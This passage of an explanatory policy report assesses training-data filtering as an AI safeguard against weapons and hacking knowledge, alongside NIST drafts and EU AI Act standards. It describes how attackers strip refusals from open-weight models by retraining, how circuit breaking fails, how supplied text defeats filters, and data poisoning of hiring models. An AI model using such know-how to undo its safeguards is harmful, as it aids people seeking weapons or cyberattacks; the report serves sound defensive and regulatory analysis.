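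The most obvious omission is a baseline. The clinics can use the matrix to find controls for an AI customer, but a single dentist with an appointment chatbot and a hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients are AI customers too. CSA tells all three to choose controls by role and system, without giving the dentist a short list to start with or the hospital a minimum it must justify falling below.

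None of the lists has the standing of SP 800-53. ISO/IEC 42001 may come closest because an international committee developed it. But ISO charges for the text, and no rule makes Annex A the default across a government, as FIPS 200 does for SP 800-53 in US federal agencies. CSA offers its matrix for free and can revise it whenever it likes. Customers could still make one of these lists a common standard by requiring it in enough contracts.

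The auditing steps in the matrix are a good start for security. To check behaviour, an auditor can use published tests for particular attacks, but someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable in a dental emergency. An international committee is unlikely to set that number for every use of AI, though dentists could plausibly set it for their own uses.

Evidence of reduced harm is the furthest from being available. CSA's package contains controls, questions, guidance and mappings, but no figures on whether organisations that use it have fewer incidents. This is unsurprising, since the matrix is less than two years old. An insurer could eventually repeat Marsh's cybersecurity study for AI, but enough of its clients would first have to answer questions about the same controls.

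## Filtering training data: one AI safeguard judged as a control

The company that rents a language model to the clinics has many other customers, and one of them might want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers usually train their models to refuse such requests. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and someone with a copy of the weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training. *Training data filtering* means removing dangerous material before the model learns from it, so that less dangerous knowledge is available to someone who removes the refusals.

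Filtering is a good test case for an AI catalog because it is a specific action, it changes the model itself, researchers have tested it, and some developers already use it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), with particular attention to hazardous biology.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, a research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their method has six steps:

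1. The researchers start with 24,453 documents that an earlier project had collected as examples of the subject.
2. A language model picks out telling words from these documents, such as "pathogen", to make a blocklist.
3. Software searches every training document for the words. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training data.
4. A *classifier*, a small model trained to sort text into types, reads the other 8% and estimates the probability that each document is dangerous.
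5. The researchers remove the documents that score above a threshold.
6. They train a new model from scratch on the rest, repeating a little of it to make up the volume.

The fourth step protects useful text. An article on how an infection spreads from a tooth to the jaw may mention pathogens several times, so a word search alone would discard it, even though the clinics' chatbot needs that knowledge. In the last phase of training, the filter removed 5.0% of documents with the classifier, compared with 9.4% without it. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous documents but also discards more harmless ones.

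Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, so it adds little for a developer that is about to train one. A developer would have to retrain a finished model from the start to use this safeguard.

### Two experiments on weapons knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that differed mainly in their training data. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology.

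The researchers first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

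The next experiment imitated an attacker who downloads a filtered model and tries to teach it the dangerous knowledge it missed. The researchers trained copies on the dangerous documents for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words). The filtered models were still substantially resistant to this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

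Even harmless training can undo some of those earlier safeguards. *Circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. The same training did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. That resistance is useful because many companies adapt open models to their own work and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

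Filtering failed in other ways:

- *Supplied text.* The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models then did well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence they tried survived an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.
- *Bad behaviour.* Filtering seems to work on precise facts that appear in few documents. It doesn't reliably prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text, and it would do nothing about a chatbot that wrongly reassures a patient with a dangerous swelling.
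- *A determined attacker.* O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They expect good training material to be the harder thing to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The first failure matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could search the web too, so the model adds little. That is fair for text a novice could find and understand alone, but a capable model can also explain a paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it.

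Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small classifier and removed every document that scored above 0.939. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

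(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filter reduced the model's margin over random guessing by a third, but that margin was very small even without the filter. Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by retraining.

They also found that a filter can do well in a trial and badly in use, so a good trial score is not enough to approve one. Their most accurate classifier, a large model with written instructions about what to flag, scored 0.96 out of 1 on test documents that the researchers had generated. When they added it as a second stage after the small classifier and filtered real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents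 differed too much from the generated ones.

### Filtering by the word

A later study by Rathi and colleagues at Anthropic and Stanford (2026) supports the general idea. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data with only its dangerous passages removed. For safety, they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology.

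*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* measured the effect of filtering mainly by how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to become as good at medical text as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 7,000 times less, according to a summary of the paper. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened with size would soon be useless.

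This differs from *Deep Ignorance* in subject, filter and measure, so it isn't an exact replication. Filtering out this subject could also be a problem for the clinics, whose chatbot needs medical knowledge. A catalog entry would have to specify what to remove, but some subjects that are hazardous for one customer are the main reason another uses the model.

### Moonshot's test on hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, because it planned to publish the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software during training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and to security exercises in the *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and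 learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

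| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The filter lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points compared with the unfiltered version. Moonshot could fairly say that the filter doubled the number of failures. A critic could reply, using the same test results, that the unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than K3 and that filtering removed only a sixth of that gain.

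The filter's small effect may be partly due to its timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Another possible reason is that hacking resembles ordinary programming. An engineer who can find and repair a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. In a post on GRAM, an alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

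Moonshot didn't want an open model to extend what AI could do in cyberattacks. It justified its decision by ranking K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old software that nobody has reviewed for years.

### A draft catalog entry

The entry below shows how the safeguard might look in the format of SP 800-53. **NIST has no such control, and the number TD-1 is invented.** The developer or a regulator would fill in the blanks.

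| Part of TD-1 | Illustrative text | Can the evidence fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Remove documents about [subjects] from the data for each stage of training. | Yes. Several teams have done this. |
| Parameter: subjects | [Specialised weapons biology] | Partly. Filtering worked well on biology and less well on hacking. |
| Parameter: method | [Classifier] with a threshold of [score] | Partly. Chen and colleagues' 0.939 applies only to their own classifier. |
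| Parameter: limit | The model scores no more than [percentage] on [test]. | No. There is no agreed test or limit. |
| Parameter: resistance | The model stays within the limit after [number] steps of retraining. | Partly. Researchers have tried 10,000 steps on small models, but nobody knows how many are enough. |
| Baseline | Required for open-weight models above [level of capability] | No. This depends on how much harm such models could do. |
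| Enhancement | Add a defence against dangerous text that users supply. | Partly. Circuit breaking helps until an attacker also retrains the model. |

The baseline row is harder to fill in for an open-weight model. An agency that applies FIPS 199 can estimate what would happen if its own records leaked, but the harm from an open-weight model depends on the strangers who download it and on what they could have done without it. It makes sense to start filtering with open models, because the developer can't recall a copy or watch how people use it. A developer that keeps its weights private can also monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, so filtering is less urgent for closed models.

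An assessment procedure could follow the pattern of SP 800-53A:

| Determination statement | What the assessor does | Could she reach a finding now? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered the data for each stage of training. | Reads the filter's code and logs, interviews the engineers, and searches a sample of the final data for blocklisted words | Yes, if the developer gives her access |
| The filter catches documents on the chosen subjects. | Has specialists label a random sample of kept and removed documents, then compares their labels with the filter's decisions | Yes, if the specialists mostly agree |
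| The filtered model scores within the limit. | Runs the chosen test, and repeats it on a version trained without the filter | Only if someone has set a limit |
| The model stays within the limit after retraining. | Trains a copy on dangerous documents for the set number of steps | Only for the attacks she tries |

So part of TD-1 is about as testable as many cyber controls. The main obstacle to testing it is secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive". They worry about competitors and copyright claims. An assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement could review these details without making them public.

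The assessor's finding on the third statement depends on the limit. Suppose she applied TD-1 to K3.1 Pro, which scored 81%. She would mark the statement "satisfied" if the limit were 85.7%, the score of the best open model in Moonshot's comparison, but "other than satisfied" if it were 33.3%, K3's score. The published experiments don't provide a reason to prefer either limit.

### A lower score and less harm

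Few cyber controls have been proven to reduce harm, so it would be unfair to demand that proof of TD-1. But the reasoning behind AC-6 is short: a thief who steals an account's password gets only that account's access.

The reasoning behind TD-1 is much longer, and any step in it could fail. The filter lowers a model's score on a test. For the filter to work as a safeguard, the lower score has to mean that the model gives worse help, the worse help has to make a real person less likely to succeed, and that person must have no other model or website to turn to.

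Researchers can test the middle of this chain by measuring *uplift*, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of uplift in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

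The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in a simplified form and with a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
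|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, even though similar models had outscored experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

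Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

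That estimate puts a rough ceiling on what filtering could have achieved. A perfect filter would leave people with an AI model no better off than people with the internet alone. If the model multiplies the success rate by *r*, the filter can reduce that rate by at most

1 − 1/*r* = 1 − 1/1.42 ≈ 30%

At the top of the range, where *r* is 2.62, filtering could reduce novices' success by at most about 62%. At the bottom, where AI slightly hinders people, filtering prevents nothing. A filter might therefore lower a model's written test score to chance while reducing novices' success by a third, or not at all. These figures apply only to mid-2025 models, novices and tasks like those in the trial. More capable models probably give more uplift, so filtering their training data could prevent more.

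A direct test of filtering would add a third group that used a filtered version of the same model. It would probably need far more than 153 people, because the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between using a model and not using one. Cyberattacks are easier to study because researchers can let agents attack practice systems without recruiting novices, though successful attacks on those systems don't show how many real victims there would be.

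### NIST's drafts on testing

NIST has begun to write guidance on both kinds of measurement. It announced a first draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the agency can't reasonably finish the document before the spring.

An earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers automated *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that software can run and score. Comments on it closed on 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary, like the AI RMF, which had already listed the lack of agreed measurement methods as a challenge.

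The details that such guidance could standardise make a large difference to a result. Moonshot allowed three attempts at each task. Suppose every task were equally hard and every attempt independent. A model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would then solve a proportion *p* on the first, where

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.81, so *p* ≈ 0.42

The same calculation for the unfiltered version gives about 0.54. The number of attempts then changes how effective the filter looks:

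| Attempts allowed | Without the cuts | As released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 42% | 12 points |
| 3 | 90.5% | 81% | 9.5 points |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99.6% | Less than half a point |

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would close more slowly than this. But an attacker with time and money can let an agent try many times, and a developer who wanted to advertise a filter could report only the first attempt. A catalog entry would have to specify the number of attempts so that different developers' scores could be compared.

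A benchmark can also cover too little. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a public response to the draft, asked NIST to recognise that safe behaviour should be tested separately from capability and security. That distinction would help the clinics, because neither a weapons test nor a security test covers how their chatbot handles an emergency.

### How long a result lasts

Pessimists can argue that AI test results go out of date too quickly for a catalog to use. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In those 14 weeks the score on its hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%, even with the filter. The comment period on NIST's uplift draft is nearly as long, so a limit based on K3 would have been out of date around the time comments closed.

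Independent tests go out of date just as fast. The UK AI Security Institute and NIST's AI centre jointly tested K3 that summer (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) and found it well behind the leading US models at cyberattacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The results were useful for judging K3, but a buyer couldn't use them to predict how its successor would perform three months later.

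A test can also be uninformative because it is too hard or too easy for current models. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a benchmark called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and leading closed models then began to make progress on it. When every model scores zero, a filter can't lower the score, so it would look useless. A model that already solves almost every task can become more dangerous without its score rising much.

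This problem is worst for uplift trials because they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Developers had released newer models by then, and have released several more generations since. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Security findings also go out of date, since a clinic can give a receptionist administrator rights the day after an assessment. But a scanner can repeat that check in minutes, while nobody can repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model.

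A test method may last longer than its results. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, and an assessor could run the same attack on next year's model with more steps. Others could also copy Moonshot's comparison of two versions, and Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same figures. TD-1 could require both tests after every further round of training. The limit would still need frequent revision, perhaps through quick releases like those of SP 800-53.

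NIST is already doing some of the preparatory work. A 2026 NIST report lists test methods and training data practices among the subjects that urgently need AI standards, and says the list came from earlier work. Another NIST publication recommends statistical models that estimate more precisely how uncertain a benchmark score is, ExecutiveGov reports. In July, the agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a testing platform with exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should help because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, whereas anyone can download the WMDP questions.

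Comparing two versions is expensive if the filter applies from the start of training, because the developer has to train the model twice. O'Brien and colleagues could afford it because their models were small, and Moonshot could because it filtered only the later stages. A developer may be able to spend less by using Rathi and colleagues' approach to measure the filter's effect on a series of small models and project it to a large one. An assessor would then have to accept a forecast instead of a test, and somebody would first need to check some of those forecasts against large models.

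The pessimists are right about the limit in TD-1. Any number NIST set today would be arbitrary and probably obsolete within a year. The optimists have the better case on the rest of the assessment procedure, because an assessor with access to the developer's records could carry out most of it now. For a safeguard like filtering, NIST could reasonably reverse the order it followed with SP 800-53 and agree on the tests before requiring anyone to adopt the control.

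## The EU AI Act: legal requirements that arrived before their standards

The European Union made AI requirements law before there were agreed ways to test whether systems met them. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires certain AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and leaves the details to standards bodies. By December 2026 the EU had approved only one of the standards it needed, and legislators had postponed the requirements that depend on them.

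### How EU law uses standards

Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. Suppose a software company wants to sell the clinics' hiring model to a dental chain in Belgium.

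Since 1985, EU legislators have put *essential requirements* in the law and left technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. By law, for example, a toy for a child under three must not have loose parts that the child could choke on. Under the European toy standard, the toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 mm wide, so a toymaker and an inspector in different countries should get the same result.

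The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, reviews the result, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law. It then becomes a *harmonised standard*, and a company that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product breaks the law. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

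Each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, much like a crosswalk from CSF outcomes to SP 800-53 controls. These annexes get a stronger check than NIST gives outside mappings, because the Commission must assess whether a standard covers the legal requirements before citing it.

### Article 15 and its missing numbers

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, but sets no numerical threshold for any of the three. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also cope with errors and faults, and resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves.

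For the hiring model, even the meaning of "accuracy" is open. Suppose 100 people apply for receptionist jobs, 20 of them would do the job well, and the model shortlists five, all from that 20. The company could report either of two figures:

share of the shortlist who would do well = 5 ÷ 5 = 100%

share of the good applicants who make the shortlist = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

In practice the company couldn't calculate the second figure, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

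A standard on accuracy could settle which figures to report, but work on it has barely begun. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on accuracy, more than three years after the Commission first asked for standards. An earlier DIN page shows a combined part on accuracy and robustness, begun in May 2025. By July 2026 that part's number was assigned to a part on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body. The list also includes a draft on evaluating computer vision, but it doesn't help with evaluating systems that rank CVs.

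StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector. Such a general document is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for hiring models, but it could still require providers to explain why they chose an accuracy measure and how they tested it.

Cybersecurity is much further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard from May 2026, sets out measures against each attack listed in Article 15. One is *data poisoning*, such as planting false hiring records so that the model learns to favour certain applicants. The provider has to try to prevent this, detect it, respond to it, repair the damage and limit the consequences. The draft requires the same for four other problems, including tampering with the model itself and inputs designed to make it fail. It then covers testing, with a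 section on acceptance criteria.

This resembles a control catalog, although the draft uses "control" more narrowly, for measures that limit an attack's consequences. The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity such as passwords and backups. The company can partly rely on the Cyber Resilience Act for those, because a system that meets that law's security requirements can also count as meeting the security part of Article 15.

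The drafters acknowledge that techniques for securing AI are not equally mature or available for every system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. SP 800-53 similarly allows compensating controls. A clinic that replaces one familiar safeguard with another can usually judge whether the two are comparable, but a provider choosing between two experimental defences against poisoned data may not know how well either works.

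According to its scope, *prEN 18282* provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The acceptance criteria share a page with a section on simulated attacks and the start of the next chapter, so there is little room for separate thresholds for hiring, exams and credit. The company will probably have to set some of these thresholds itself.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

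The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises the request and extends the deadline to August |
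| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the extended deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go out for comment |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, on quality management |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes its postponement of the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the quality management standard |

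The date of the request comes from the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and the last adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is one of the three May drafts.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Its preamble lists the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of a year.

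The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan around those dates, but the duties will take effect even if the standards are late again.

In December 2026 the company selling the hiring model has few standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard and describes the rest as still in development. The available standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for developing, testing and monitoring their systems. The Commission asked for a new standard because it considered the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing AI management standard,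 too different from the Act's. Following EN 18286 lets the company show that it has a procedure for testing its hiring model, but not that the model is accurate.

The other standards will miss the end-of-2026 target. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, lists publication for 12 January 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, is listed for 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment eight months late, and the logging draft fifteen months late.

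The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite the cybersecurity and logging standards, companies will have the cybersecurity standard about seven months before the hiring rules apply and the logging standard about three months before. EN 18286 took roughly a year to go from public comment to citation. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment by about the end of 2026 to be cited before the hiring rules apply, and the project opened only in August.

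If standards don't arrive, the Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. But the Commission would then have to answer the questions that have delayed the standards bodies, such as how to measure the accuracy of a hiring model.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards being prepared are for high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language model behind the clinics' chatbot, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission relies instead on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the rules for these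 models began to apply.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under Commitment 5 of that chapter, developers put appropriate safety measures in place throughout a model's life, so that its systemic risks stay acceptable. The measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, including further training by an attacker. They must also suit how the developer releases the model, for example with open weights. Examples in the Code include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to only a few users at first.

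The Code deals with the lack of settled methods in several ways. It offers the measures as examples, so a developer can drop one that stops working. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" testing instead of a named test, so the requirement rises as methods improve. Developers define their own levels of risk in advance, explain why they consider a level acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code also acknowledges that a developer may find a better method than the ones listed.

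A signatory that released an open-weight model with a filter like Moonshot's could cite the filter under Commitment 5. It would then have to argue that the filter is "sufficiently" robust and that the model poses an acceptable risk even if, like Moonshot's, it still scores 81% on a hacking test. The AI Office could disagree, but the Code specifies no maximum score or number of retraining steps that either side could cite. These are the same values that nobody could fill in for TD-1, the invented control on filtering.

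The Code is still more useful than a bare outcome because a signatory has to put its reasoning in writing and show it to a regulator, whereas an organisation using the AI RMF can choose its own risk tolerance without telling anyone. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. The EU regulation describes the legal effect of such codes as limited.

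### When regulators can require results

A theory from 2003 helps explain why the EU finished a standard on management long before one on accuracy. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and a regulator can intervene at any stage. It can require a technology, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney. It can require a result, such as keeping smoke below a set limit, and let the factory decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the factory to study its own risks, write a plan and keep records, which Coglianese and Lazer call *management-based regulation*.

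They argue that the best choice depends on how similar the companies are and how easily the regulator can measure results:

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are similar | Require results or technologies | Require technologies |
| Companies differ | Require results | Require planning |

Food safety is one of their main cases. An inspector can't test every fish fillet for bacteria, and a cannery works differently from a smokehouse. US regulators therefore require each company to identify where contamination could occur in its own process and monitor those points.

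Most high-risk AI belongs in the same corner of the table. A hiring model, an exam scorer and a surgical robot have little in common, and their results are hard to measure for different reasons. The theory predicts that regulators will require planning, and so far they mostly have. The Code of Practice and the AI RMF also rely heavily on companies' own assessments. But decades of quality management standards from other industries would have made EN 18286 easier to draft whether or not the theory is right, so the EU's experience isn't a clean test of it.

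A well-known weakness of planning rules is that a company may plan badly or ignore its plan. Coglianese and Lazer discuss a Massachusetts law that requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plan. This can work when a factory discovers that using fewer chemicals would save money. The company selling the hiring model has less reason to look for bias, because it would have to pay to fix a problem that its customers probably can't see. A regulator therefore has to judge whether the company's plan is good enough and whether the company is following it, which takes expertise and some shared idea of what a good plan contains.

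The table also suggests where AI rules could require more than planning. A regulator could require the clinics' chatbot to connect a patient to the on-call dentist when it should, because an assessor can easily test whether it does. The few companies that train the largest models are fairly similar to one another, so a regulator could require them to use certain technologies if it knew which ones worked. Filtering out specialised weapons biology is a plausible candidate because it is inexpensive and early experiments support it.

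### Too early or too late

The case against premature standards is stronger in the EU than in the United States, because following a harmonised standard brings legal protection. Suppose the accuracy standard required only an average accuracy figure. The company could report that its model is 90% accurate and gain the presumption of conformity for that requirement, even if the model were only 65% accurate for applicants over 55. An authority that objected would have to prove that the model broke the law. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but the standard would protect companies until the Commission did so.

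The emergency measures of October 2025 make such mistakes more likely. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public comment stage ends in a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC skip the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They stress that anyone can still comment through a national standards body, and that work on the next version will start at once. NIST also corrects SP 800-53 after publication, but can do so in weeks. The EU has waited more than three years for the first version of most of these standards, so correcting a weak test may also take a long time.

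Who writes the standards also matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. When the group asked which organisations the experts came from, the Commission replied that it held no documents with this information. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Without it, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a lenient test reflects the limits of the science or the interests of the companies that helped write it.

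The Omnibus preamble warns that without standards and guidance, compliance would cost more and national authorities might interpret the same rule differently. A small software company may give up on selling in Belgium or Portugal if, unlike a large one, it can't pay lawyers to defend its own measure of accuracy in each country. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, argued before the postponement that standards and guidelines were needed before the Act started to apply, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith.

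Postponing the rules avoids that problem but delays safeguards for the people the Act is meant to protect. Applicants for receptionist jobs will wait another 16 months. Some will wait much longer, because a hiring model already on the market before 2 December 2027 generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The company therefore has a reason to launch its model before that date and avoid significant design changes afterward.

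Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the postponement from the other direction, arguing that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that legislators have only delayed the problem. If she is right, finished standards won't solve it, since they would give companies precise instructions for meeting requirements that are too strict. Those instructions would at least let legislators estimate the cost of compliance, which is hard to do while nobody knows what "appropriate" accuracy means.

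The two sides are partly arguing about different requirements. Setting a minimum accuracy for hiring models now would be premature. But a short standard could already require companies to report accuracy separately for older and younger applicants, describe the test data, and state that they don't know how rejected applicants would have performed. Such rules are unlikely to lock in bad practice, and the reports would give regulators evidence for setting a minimum later. The EU would need a much faster way to revise its standards for this to work well.

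If the accuracy standard isn't ready by 2 December 2027, Article 15 will still apply to new hiring models. The company will have to choose its own measure of accuracy, state the figure in its instructions, and defend it to an authority that has no agreed measure either.
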